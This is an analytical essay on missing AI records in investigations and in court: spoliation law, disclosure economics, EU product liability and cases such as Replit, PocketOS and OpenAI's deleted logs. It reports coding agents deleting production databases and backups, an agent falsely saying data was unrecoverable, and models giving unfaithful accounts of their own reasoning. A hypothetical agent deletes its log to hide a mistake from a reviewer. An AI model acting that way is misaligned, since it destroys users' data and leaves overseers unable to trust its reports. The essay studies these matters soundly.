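When a record is missing, an agent's answer to questions about it can be wrong. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the product. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, a recoverable record would have stayed missing. The agent's false statement wasn't necessarily a lie, since it may have had no information about Replit's backups and produced an answer that sounded plausible. To show that the agent was hiding something, an investigator would need evidence that it had information to the contrary, such as a help page about restoring databases that it read earlier in the session. In either case, whoever runs the backups is better placed than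 the agent to say whether the data can be restored.

An agent's admission of guilt needs the same care. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. When the company's founder asked the agent to explain, it wrote what became known as a "confession", admitting that it had guessed instead of checking.

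Parts of such a confession can be checked. The hosting company's logs can show that the deletion ran, and the transcript can show whether the agent looked anything up first. The claim that it guessed is harder to check, because it concerns what caused the agent's decision. The agent might instead have misread a document or confused two systems. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. An investigator choosing between these explanations should start with what the agent wrote before the deletion.

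A person's confession can be strong evidence because people rarely admit to serious mistakes they didn't make. A model's confession is weaker evidence because the model has no job or reputation to protect, and its training encourages it to give helpful answers and to apologise when a user is upset. Suppose a model that had guessed would confess to guessing in 90% of cases, and a model that had misread a document would make the same confession in 80% of cases. The confession would then raise the odds that the model guessed, rather than misread the document, by only about 12%.

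A more basic problem is that the model may have no memory of its reasons. The harness saved the text the model wrote but not the calculation behind it. When someone later asks about those reasons, the model receives the text of the session, or whatever remains after compaction, and writes an answer that fits that text. In a new session, it may have only the question. It is in much the same position as the Sol agents that explained other agents' behaviour to Wijk and colleagues.

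Anthropic's researchers observed a mismatch of this kind in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one instead of the calculation it had performed.

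This doesn't make later explanations worthless. Within one session, the model processes its earlier text again, and that may reactivate some of what originally led to the decision. The explanation may also point to a file or message that an investigator had overlooked. But investigators should test it before giving it any weight as a memory:

- Give the same transcript to a different model and ask why the agent acted as it did. If the answer is the same, the agent's own account may contain nothing that an outside reader couldn't have worked out.
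- Ask the agent several times, using both neutral and accusing questions. If it admits to guessing only when the question implies that it guessed, the wording probably produced the admission.
- Add an invented action to a copy of the transcript and ask the agent why it took that action. If it gives a confident reason, it is capable of explaining things it never did.

These tests require access to the model. In the Hugging Face case, neither the outside investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. If the model is still available, an investigator should copy the transcript before questioning it, because a long exchange could trigger compaction.

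## Spoliation and adverse inference in court

A court has to decide a case even when nobody can recover a missing record or establish why it disappeared. English judges had a rule for this by 1722, when the King's Bench decided *Armory v Delamirie*. According to the case report, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh the jewel and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, and when the boy refused, the shop gave back the empty setting.

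The boy sued, but the jury couldn't value the jewel because nobody had produced it. A summary of *Armory v Delamirie* reports that the court told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best.

The goldsmith had withheld evidence, but later judges applied the case to evidence that had gone missing. In *Gray v Haig and Son* (1855), a man had removed account books after a dispute about the accounts began. The judge considered himself bound to believe that the books would have confirmed the evidence against the man. Lawyers would now call the removal spoliation. An adverse inference is the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence.

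### Three reasons for the rule

One reason for an adverse inference is that people tend to destroy evidence that would hurt them, so the destruction suggests that the evidence was unfavorable. Another is deterrence, since many parties with damaging records would destroy them if they did no worse that way than by producing them. The third is fairness, because the party that caused the uncertainty should bear the loss when nobody can find out the truth.

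In Armory's case, all three reasons favoured the boy, but they didn't support the same sum. Suppose stones of the right size were worth between £5 and £100, with an average of £20. The goldsmith had seen the stone, so his refusal to produce it suggests it was worth more than average. But he might have kept a £40 stone too, so his refusal doesn't show that it was worth £100. Charging him £100 makes sense only as a deterrent or as a way of making him bear the uncertainty. Staughton J took the same approach in *Indian Oil Corporation v Greenstone Shipping SA* (1988), a dispute over two owners' oil mixed on a ship. He said that a wrongdoer who prevents the innocent party from proving how much was taken is liable "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances".

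The three reasons can also disagree about whether there should be any remedy:

| What happened to a company's log | Suggests harmful contents? | Would a penalty deter? | Who should bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a complaint, a manager deleted the only copy | Yes | Yes | The company |
| After a complaint, an employee forgot to turn off automatic deletion | Hardly, because the software would have deleted any log | It would encourage more care | The company |
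| A manager deleted it, but a full copy survives | Yes, but the copy is better evidence | Yes | Nobody, because no evidence is lost |
| Automatic deletion removed it before anyone could foresee a dispute | No | There was nothing wrong to deter | Usually whoever has to prove the claim |

American courts disagreed for years about the second row.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information in US federal civil cases. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, explains how the current version, in force since 1 December 2015, works. A judge has to answer up to six questions:

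1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information? The duty begins when the party should anticipate a lawsuit, for example on receiving a letter threatening one, and covers information relevant to it.
2. Is the information lost?
3. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it? The steps don't have to be perfect.
4. Can further discovery, the formal exchange of evidence before trial, restore or replace it? If so, the rule provides no remedy.
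5. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If it did, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge may let both sides tell the jury about the loss.
6. Did the party act with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation"? Only then may the judge presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against that party.

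Allman treats harm to the other side as necessary for the severe measures too. Under the official committee note to the rule, however, the judge need not find harm separately, because a finding of intent can itself support the conclusion that the loss caused harm.

The second question can be hard to answer even when someone has clearly deleted something. In one case in the US District Court for the District of Delaware, a forensic expert examined a man's text messages after he had deleted some, and reported that no analysis could confirm when he had deleted a message or determine how many were gone.

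Intent is usually the hardest part to prove. Allman lists the circumstances courts consider, including when and how the party deleted the information, why some of it survived, and what the organisation's policies required. A breach of duty isn't enough, because then every violation of the rule would count as intentional, according to *Hernandez v. DiBiaso*, a March 2026 ruling from Illinois quoted in EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026). In an earlier case involving a drug company, the court thought it "just as likely" that someone had approved a deletion through inattention, so the party alleging intent hadn't shown that it was more likely than not.

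The timing of a gap in the records can be enough for a court to infer intent. Twigger, who hosts a podcast on electronic evidence, describes *Peddada v. Catholic Health Initiatives Colorado*, in which a magistrate judge inferred intent without direct forensic proof, partly by comparing the party's messages with other people's. In its *Case of the Week Blog Series*, the e-discovery association ACEDS says the record contained texts about work stress from before and after a man was fired, but none from around that time. The judge thought it defied common sense that nobody had sent any, but declined to dismiss the case. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a log missing exactly the disputed minutes.

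### Why carelessness stopped being enough

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that had merely been negligent. The best-known decision was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), in which the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states held that negligence was enough. According to Allman, appeals courts in three other regions had also accepted negligence, and the one in Washington, DC had done so in at least one situation.

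The argument for this approach is that each side should bear the risk of its own negligence. A customer can't prove what a lost log contained and usually can't prove what the company's employees were thinking. If the company faces no consequences for carelessness, the customer bears the harm. A company might even benefit from keeping records for a short time and never checking whether it should keep them longer.

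The committee that wrote the 2015 rule relied on the evidential reason. If a company forgets to turn off a 30-day deletion timer, the timer destroys helpful and harmful logs alike. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the loss is not evidence of what the log contained. Allman calls a motive to conceal the "backbone" of the adverse inference. Telling a jury to presume the log was harmful could affect the verdict more than the log itself would have. Companies also complained that fear of sanctions made them keep enormous amounts of data nobody would ever need.

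The committee was right that a purely accidental loss is no evidence of what the record contained. But carelessness can depend on the contents. Someone who has read a damaging log may be slower to save it than someone who has read a helpful one, without ever deciding to destroy it. The evidential argument also doesn't address the argument from fairness, which the rule addresses only in part, through the measures available under the fifth question. In a case about carelessly handled surveillance video, for example, the court planned to let the parties present evidence about the failure to preserve the video and to tell the jury to consider that evidence with the rest.

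### Cases about automatic deletion and machine records

In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, BrandTotal had collected data from Facebook and lost some of its logs because a system deleted records after 30 days. Sidley's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* reports that the judge found that BrandTotal should have preserved the data once Meta first sued, that the data were irreplaceable, and that their loss made it harder for Meta to prove what BrandTotal had done. But Meta hadn't shown intent, so in June 2022 the judge refused an adverse inference.

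Four years later, a court treated an insurer that left automatic deletion running more harshly. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes a dispute between the insurer Cincinnati and its customer H.D. Smith. Cincinnati had not suspended the automatic deletion of employees' files and later reported that some were no longer available. On 22 July 2026, the court found intentional spoliation and imposed sanctions under Rule 37(e). The deletion setting alone therefore doesn't show whether someone left it on by oversight or by choice.

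Courts have also inferred intent from how a company treated a record after saving it. In *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017), a railway lost data from a locomotive's event recorder, a machine record much like an AI agent's log. The court called the failures of the railway's employees "stunningly derelict" and found them serious enough to infer that the company intended to deprive the injured plaintiff of the evidence.

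A record can be lost in practice even if the file survives. In *DoubleLine v. Odebrecht* (2021), people at Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction group, had destroyed the encryption keys to a system that recorded bribes. Without the keys nobody could read the data, and the court allowed an adverse inference.

### A graded remedy in Delaware

Delaware's state court rule is similar to the federal one, but a judge there can presume that lost information was unfavourable if the party was reckless, even if it didn't intend to hide anything. *Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Failure to Preserve Electronically Stored Information* (Laster, 2024) shows how a judge can match the remedy to the harm.

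Alexander Denner ran the hedge fund Sarissa and was a director of the biotechnology company Bioverativ. In May 2017, the drug company Sanofi privately told Denner and another director that it was interested in buying Bioverativ for $90 a share, when the shares cost about $55. Within a week, Sarissa had bought about a million Bioverativ shares. A shareholder later sued, alleging what amounted to insider trading, and asked for Denner's text messages.

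Denner had received three litigation holds (notices to preserve evidence) and had done nothing. He thought his texts had disappeared when he bought a new iPhone. Sarissa's general counsel thought his had disappeared during a repair, after he dropped his phone in a swimming pool. Neither reported losing photos or contacts. The general counsel was also missing texts from the days after the repair, which the repair could not explain. The head trader admitted that his phone deleted texts after 30 days and that he had never changed the setting.

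Laster ordered three remedies:

- The shareholder could no longer use the texts to prove the case. The court would therefore presume that Sarissa had traded on Sanofi's private approach, and that this trading had made the sale process unreasonable.
- The shareholder also couldn't use the texts to question Denner and the other defence witnesses. To rebut the presumptions or prove a defence, the defendants would need "clear and convincing" evidence instead of merely showing that their account was more likely than not.
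- The defendants had to pay what the shareholder had spent on the issue, including the cost of establishing that the texts weren't available elsewhere.

The presumptions didn't end the case, because the defendants could still rebut them.

In May 2026, Laster imposed sanctions again, in a case about the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment. *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*, by Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues, summarises the decision. According to the opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, senior people received litigation holds but never checked the settings of their messaging app, Signal. They also manually set some chats to delete messages within hours or less. One participant in a Signal chat can change this setting for everyone, which can erase the copies on other people's phones too.

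### The rule in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the duty to preserve documents begins as soon as somebody contemplates litigation. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains that solicitors must then tell their clients to keep relevant documents, including electronic ones that a retention policy would normally delete. English civil trials rarely have juries, so courts have little need for detailed rules on jury instructions. The trial judge decides what to infer from missing evidence, as in *Gray v Haig*.

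### Lost prompts and outputs in the OpenAI copyright case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. Each side has accused the other of losing AI records.

OpenAI complained about missing logs from ChatExplorer, a tool that Times employees use to work with OpenAI's models. The logs covered about five months, from November 2023 to March 2024. According to *Opinion & Order re NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (Wang, 2025), the newspaper said that its lawyers had ordered a litigation hold, but the employee responsible believed that a one-year retention policy already covered the logs. In fact, the system deleted them after 90 days.

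On 19 September 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that Rule 37(e) did not apply to this loss because the logs weren't relevant. How Times employees used OpenAI's models had no bearing on the legal question, which was what OpenAI had done with the newspaper's articles. Wang also cited an earlier decision that requires a party alleging spoliation to show that the lost information would have supported its own claim. She therefore didn't reach the next issue, whether a wrong retention setting is a failure to take reasonable steps.

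The publishers' complaint is about ChatGPT's outputs, and logs of those outputs could show how often it reproduces their articles. In a May 2025 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang addressed OpenAI's deletion of these logs and required the company to preserve them from then on. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order over OpenAI's objection and said it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

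If Stein is right, the surviving chats understate how much infringement took place. But the users' motive for deleting chats doesn't show that OpenAI meant to hide anything, and Rule 37(e) reserves its severe measures for a *party* that intended to deprive the other side of evidence.

In July 2026, the news publishers suing OpenAI asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after the first lawsuit and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that deletions continued after the May 2025 order and affected an agreed sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had to replace over a million of these, about 5%, because the originals no longer existed.

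The effect of assuming that every deleted conversation contained the disputed behaviour depends on how common that behaviour is in the rest. Suppose 5% of conversations were deleted and 0.5% of the remaining ones contain copied articles. If all the deleted ones also contained copied articles, the true rate would be about 5.5%, eleven times as high. If the rate among the remaining conversations were 40%, the same assumption would raise it only to 43%. These are worst cases, and the deleted conversations may have been much like the rest.

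The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI responds that the request misrepresents events and treats routine practices as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). It also calls the request an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

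In March, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), and no ruling on the July request appears to have been published by early December. The compressed conversations raise the second question under Rule 37(e), whether the information is lost. Data that OpenAI can decompress at some cost may not count as lost, unlike data whose encryption key somebody has destroyed. To get an adverse inference from the deleted conversations, the publishers would still need to prove intent, and OpenAI can point to users' deletion requests and its privacy commitments as other reasons for the deletions.

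### Deleted chat histories

The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama drew an adverse inference from a deleted chatbot history in *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026). H. Gregory Harp, a lawyer in the case, had filed a brief containing four invented quotations. At a hearing on 20 April 2026, Harp denied that AI had written any of the brief but admitted to using ChatGPT for "a general search". The judge ordered him to hand over the ChatGPT history by 29 April.

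Harp cancelled the account on 23 April. A confirmation email arrived at 6:21 a.m. and gave the end of access as 30 April, a day after the deadline. Four minutes later, another email confirmed that Harp had requested a refund for the remaining days. The refund came to $5.27, and access ended early. Harp told the court at the April hearing that the account was free, but Harp's emails showed the purchase of a paid subscription in November 2025, four days before the brief was due to be cited against Regions Bank.

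The judge inferred that the deleted history would have shown ChatGPT producing the quotations. Harp attributed the deletion to distress at having used ChatGPT at all. But a history with no invented quotations would have been Harp's best defence, so a lawyer who had one would have had a strong reason to keep it. This makes the evidential case for an adverse inference unusually strong. The court, however, based the inference on bad faith, and wrote that its sanctions would stand whether or not Harp had used AI. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) reports that the sanctions included a public reprimand and a six-month suspension from practising in that court's district.

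In a second 2026 case, the deleted history mattered less because part of it survived elsewhere. *The CEO's Chatbot History at Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026) describes how the chief executive of the games company Krafton asked ChatGPT for ways to avoid a large payment to the founders of a studio it had bought, and later deleted the queries. Krafton said the queries dated from before it could reasonably have anticipated a lawsuit. But the executive had pasted ChatGPT's answers into messages to colleagues, and a Delaware court relied on those in ruling against the company.

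The court published no decision on the deletion. Krafton in turn accused the studio's leaders of spoliation. On the day they were fired, one of them had suggested that the others check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything "incriminating". That message is evidence that the sender wanted to find such material, but it doesn't show that anyone deleted any. The court may still deal with these accusations in the damages phase.

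Sometimes the missing evidence is the AI system itself. In Rhoden and Jackley's *Defendants' Motion for Spoliation Remedy* (2026), South Dakota officials complained that an organisation called Mayday had removed a chatbot from its website. They asked the court to make Mayday restore it temporarily so that they could examine and photograph it, or else to admit a substitute exhibit. A restored chatbot would replace the lost evidence only if it ran the same model with the same instructions as before.

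### When an agent deletes its own log

Courts have said little so far about what preserving AI records requires. They don't appear to have settled which steps are reasonable, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods. The following invented case shows where the difficulties lie.

A freight company uses an agent to manage bookings. On 2 March, the agent cancels a customer's shipment. On 9 March, the customer writes to the company threatening to sue. Nobody copies the agent's log or changes its permissions, and on 16 March the agent deletes the log. The model's provider keeps prompts and responses for 30 days, so it deletes its copy on 1 April. The customer asks for the log in May.

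The company's duty to preserve the log began by 9 March at the latest. If the agent had deleted the log on 5 March, the company might have had no duty under the rule, unless it already had reason to expect a lawsuit. By May both the log and the provider's copy were lost. If no other evidence explains the cancellation, the loss has probably prejudiced the customer's case.

The third question is whether the company took *reasonable steps*. After the customer's letter, it could have copied the log, removed the agent's permission to delete it, and asked the provider to keep its copy. Each step would have taken little effort. The provider's copy may also have been the company's responsibility. Subject to Inquiry explains that a company may legally control data on a vendor's server if it has a contractual right to retrieve the data or can in practice have the vendor suspend deletion. HaystackID,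 an e-discovery vendor, notes in its newsletter that the company holding much of an agent's record may not be part of the lawsuit and so may be under no litigation hold.

Poor configuration could therefore count as a failure to take reasonable steps. The judges in the BrandTotal and Cincinnati cases treated leaving a deletion timer running as a failure to preserve, and giving an agent the power to delete its own log creates a similar risk. The company could argue that a timer is certain to delete files, while an agent might never do so. That argument became weaker once the deletions at Replit and PocketOS were widely known. It would be stronger if the company had moved the log to protected storage and the agent had found an unexpected way in.

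Intent depends on why the log disappeared:

| What happened on 16 March | Evidence that the log was harmful | Evidence that the company intended to deprive the customer of it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted all its old logs to free disk space | Almost none | None |
| The agent wrote that it was deleting the log to hide a mistake from the company's reviewer | Strong | Little, unless someone at the company knew |
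| An engineer who had read the customer's letter saw what the agent was about to do and let it continue | Some | Substantial |
| A manager told the agent to remove records of the shipment | Strong | Strong |

In the last two rows, a person has the intent, and the agent is only the means of deletion. The second row is harder because the rule concerns the intent of a party, and an AI model is not a party. Levine and Medina quote a Michigan federal court that called ChatGPT and similar programs "tools, not persons", although the issue there was the confidentiality of material prepared for a lawsuit.

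A court could instead treat the agent like an employee. Allman explains that courts use a version of *respondeat superior*, the principle that employers answer for what their employees do at work, to decide what a corporation intended. In *Decker v. Target*, the court found that the retailer had acted with intent because it hadn't properly instructed the employees who didn't keep the missing records. That approach depends on the company's own failings, so a court could apply it to a badly supervised agent without deciding whether software can intend anything.

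A company that sets up an agent in order to destroy evidence already has the necessary intent, as in the last row of the table. Courts therefore don't need to treat the agent's aim as the company's own to stop companies from escaping responsibility by deliberately leaving the deletion to software. Attributing the aim to the company might also fail to satisfy the rule in the second row, where the agent's aim was to mislead a reviewer, not to deprive a customer of evidence in a lawsuit.

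In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more broadly that the law should hold AI agents to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible for meeting those standards. This fits the third question under Rule 37(e) well, since reasonable steps are already an objective standard. It fits the sixth less well, because Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an action. The 2015 rule requires a specific purpose, and its drafters deliberately excluded carelessness.

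The customer may not need an adverse inference in the second row. If the agent's reasoning survives, the customer can show the jury that the agent described a mistake and a wish to hide it. The jury could then weigh this like any other evidence, after hearing how reliable such reasoning is. Allman accepts that lost information can properly be used as evidence without a finding of intent, but wants that finding wherever a jury might overreact to mere negligence.

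### What an investigator outside court can borrow

Several of the court's questions are useful in any investigation. Investigators can ask when a company first had reason to preserve a log, who was told, and what they changed afterwards, which helps establish whether the log should exist. They can also ask whether another source can replace it, which may recover the evidence. They can test explanations for the loss as Laster did, by checking whether the claimed cause would have destroyed these records and no others, on those dates.

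The threshold for intent is a legal rule, and investigators shouldn't copy it. Suppose a company's log is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Accidents destroy 5% of logs of either kind, and employees deliberately destroy 4% of the harmful ones. A harmful log then has an 8.8% chance of disappearing (4%, plus 5% of the other 96%), and a harmless one has a 5% chance. If a log is missing, the probability that somebody destroyed it deliberately is only about 29%, so a federal court with no other evidence couldn't presume that it was harmful. But an investigator should report that the probability that it was harmful has risen from 50% to 64%.

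A sanction can also lead a court to a finding that the evidence alone would not support. "Clear and convincing" evidence has no official percentage, but suppose a judge requires a probability of 75%. A defence that is 70% likely to be true would then fail, although it would have succeeded under the normal standard. The defendants might deserve that for losing their texts, but an investigator would be wrong to cite the judgment later as proof that the defence was false. The same caution applies where a statute requires a court to presume facts against a party that refuses to disclose evidence.

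The lack of a sanction doesn't clear anyone either. The Times avoided one because its lost logs were irrelevant, and BrandTotal avoided an adverse inference because Meta couldn't prove intent. In the freight company's case, an investigator could report that the company had reason to keep the log from 9 March but left the agent able to delete it, and that the agent did so a week later. A court could separately decide whether the company should pay for the cancelled shipment, even if no one ever learns why the agent cancelled the booking.

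## Records that exist but are withheld

Some missing records exist, but the company that holds them has decided not to release them. That decision can be evidence about their contents, because the company can usually read the records before deciding. Economists have studied how much such a refusal should change what other people believe.

### Why silence can be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, in papers cited by a column on VoxEU. In a hypothetical example, auditors have scored the safety of many companies' agents, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company can publish its score or keep it private, but can't publish a false one. Customers prefer safer agents.

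If no company published, customers would assume that each had the average score, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Customers would infer that the companies still silent were all below 0.5 and averaged 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, which would lower the average of the rest to 0.125. This continues until every company with a score above 0 has published, so customers can take silence to mean the worst possible score.

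This result assumes that every company has a score and everybody knows it has one, that publishing costs nothing, and that customers work out what silence implies. An investigator can't rely on any of these assumptions.

### When the holder may have no record

A company that doesn't produce a transcript may not have one. In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye changed the model to allow for this. In his version, some companies have no record and can't prove it, so a company with a bad record can stay silent and look like one of them.

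Let q be the share of holders with no record, and t the score above which the others disclose. The silent group consists of holders without a record, whose average quality is ½, and holders hiding a score below t, whose average is t/2. A holder with a score of exactly t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the average of the whole silent group must also be t:

t = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

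The solution is t = √q / (1 + √q), which gives these results:

| Holders with no record | Holders with a record disclose if it is above | Silence should be read as | Silent holders who are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 90% |

If 500 of 1,000 holders have no record, about 207 of the other 500 score below 0.41 and stay silent. Those 207 average 0.21 and the 500 without a record average 0.5, so all 707 silent holders average 0.41.

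These figures are averages, and an investigator may care more about a particular outcome, such as a score below 0.2. The chance of such a score is 20% before anyone decides whether to disclose. Silence raises it only to 28% if half of holders have no record, but to 63% if a tenth have none.

A refusal to hand over a record is much more informative once an investigator has shown that the record exists. Retention settings, a provider's bills and control tests can help show this. A holder with something to hide benefits from doubt about whether the record exists, so "we don't have it" needs checking as carefully as any other claim.

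### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. One player had private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and another player had to act without knowing what had been withheld. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

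The informed players' expectations about how others would respond were accurate on average, and the more they expected silence to help them, the more they withheld. Suppose every company in the audit example has a score, but customers assume that a silent company scored 0.4. Every company below 0.4 will then stay silent. The silent companies' true average is 0.2, so customers will think these companies' agents are twice as safe as they are.

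Investigators need feedback to learn how suspicious to be when a record is withheld, but they seldom find out what the record contained. An investigator who has read a hundred refusals but never seen the documents has had little chance to learn this.

### Good reasons to withhold a good record

Investigators can also be too suspicious of a withheld record. A company might refuse to release a transcript because it contains a customer's medical details, a password, information about an unfixed software flaw, or reasoning that competitors could use to train their own models, even if the agent behaved perfectly.

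In Dye's model, a legal or contractual ban on disclosure has the same effect as having no record, provided that the ban applies equally to good and bad records. If 10% of holders have no record and a ban stops another 40% from showing theirs, readers should treat silence as 0.41, rather than the 0.24 that would apply without the ban.

A company is often allowed to disclose a record but would be harmed by doing so. Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing a score does as much damage as losing 0.1 points. Only companies scoring above 0.2 will publish, so customers should assume that silent companies average 0.1. If the damage is 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and the average for silent companies rises to 0.3. If the damage is 0.5 or more, no company publishes, and customers learn nothing from silence.

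An investigator can test a company's stated reason for withholding a record by offering a form of access that addresses it. For example, the company could black out names to protect privacy, or let an outside expert read the transcript under a confidentiality agreement to keep it from competitors. If the company refuses these offers too, that is stronger evidence that the contents are bad, although it may still distrust the expert or find blacking out names too expensive.

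### A presumption in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives courts a way to respond when a company refuses to show its records. It lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier, so the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. National governments have to write the directive into their own law.

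Suppose an AI assistant deletes a family's photo collection. The text from the Council of the European Union covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes, so the family could claim for material losses. PocketOS couldn't have used it to claim for its production database. The family's case would go through these steps:

1. *Request.* The family asks the court to make the developer disclose the transcript. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the assistant's last message and the empty folder.
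2. *Order.* The court orders disclosure of relevant evidence that the developer has at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets and confidentiality, and can take measures to keep a trade secret confidential during and after the case. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
3. *Failure to disclose.* If the developer doesn't produce the transcript, the court must presume that the assistant was defective.
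4. *Causation.* The family still has to prove the damage and show that the defect caused it. But once they have established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
5. *Rebuttal.* The developer can try to disprove either presumption, for example with a backup service's log showing that a family member deleted the photos.

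Article 10 doesn't mention the developer's motive, so the family needn't prove intent, although they would have to for a similar presumption under Rule 37(e) in the United States. The presumption puts the risk of nondisclosure on the developer and doesn't depend on what the transcript probably contains. The court must therefore presume a defect even if the developer refuses only to protect a valuable technique. The court's power to protect trade secrets makes that result fairer, because the developer could have shown the transcript without making it public.

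In terms of Dye's model, the law increases the penalty for silence. If courts treated every silence as a score of 0, anyone with a record would do better by disclosing it, unless disclosure was very expensive. But courts would also penalise defendants who had no record. The directive reduces this problem by covering only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the assistant never wrote a transcript, Article 9 doesn't require the developer to disclose one.

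This could encourage developers to keep fewer records, but a separate presumption limits the benefit of doing so. It applies if proof remains excessively difficult after any disclosure, because of technical complexity or another obstacle, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. A family without a transcript might qualify, but they would have to show more than if the developer had refused to disclose one.

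Claimants also need to sue a company that has the records. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that when a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or its representative in the EU may be liable. An importer may never have had the developer's transcripts, so suing only the importer might not get them disclosed.

The law firm CMS warns that the presumption may tempt manufacturers to disclose enormous amounts of material. That could bury the useful record among thousands of others, which is one reason for courts to use their power to require an understandable presentation. CMS also points out that manufacturers, sometimes against their own interests, would be doing work that independent experts have mostly done until now.

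The European Commission had proposed similar rules for fault-based claims in a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The Tesla crash snapshot

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to tell a refusal to hand over records from a failed search for them. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

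After a crash, a Tesla normally packages data from its cameras and other systems into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo wanted the snapshot because it would show what Autopilot had detected. Tesla said it had never received one from this car.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's explanation. Tesla's system normally lists each snapshot in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then stores the separate files under another ID for the trip. When the plaintiffs asked for crash data in May 2023, Tesla searched for both IDs, found neither, and concluded that the car hadn't sent the snapshot. But the same search had found camera videos and diagnostic data from the crash, so some data had evidently reached Tesla. This made the missing snapshot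 more surprising and was a reason to search in other ways.

In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes, the hacker found the crash data, which the car had marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that it had had the data on its own servers all along.

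The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had hidden the snapshot and tried to delete it. A Tesla service technician, who examined the car's parts for the police about two months after the crash, had told an investigator that the data were corrupted. The technician also testified to never powering on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. That is hard to reconcile with the data having been on Tesla's servers throughout, unless the person deleted only one copy or an index entry.

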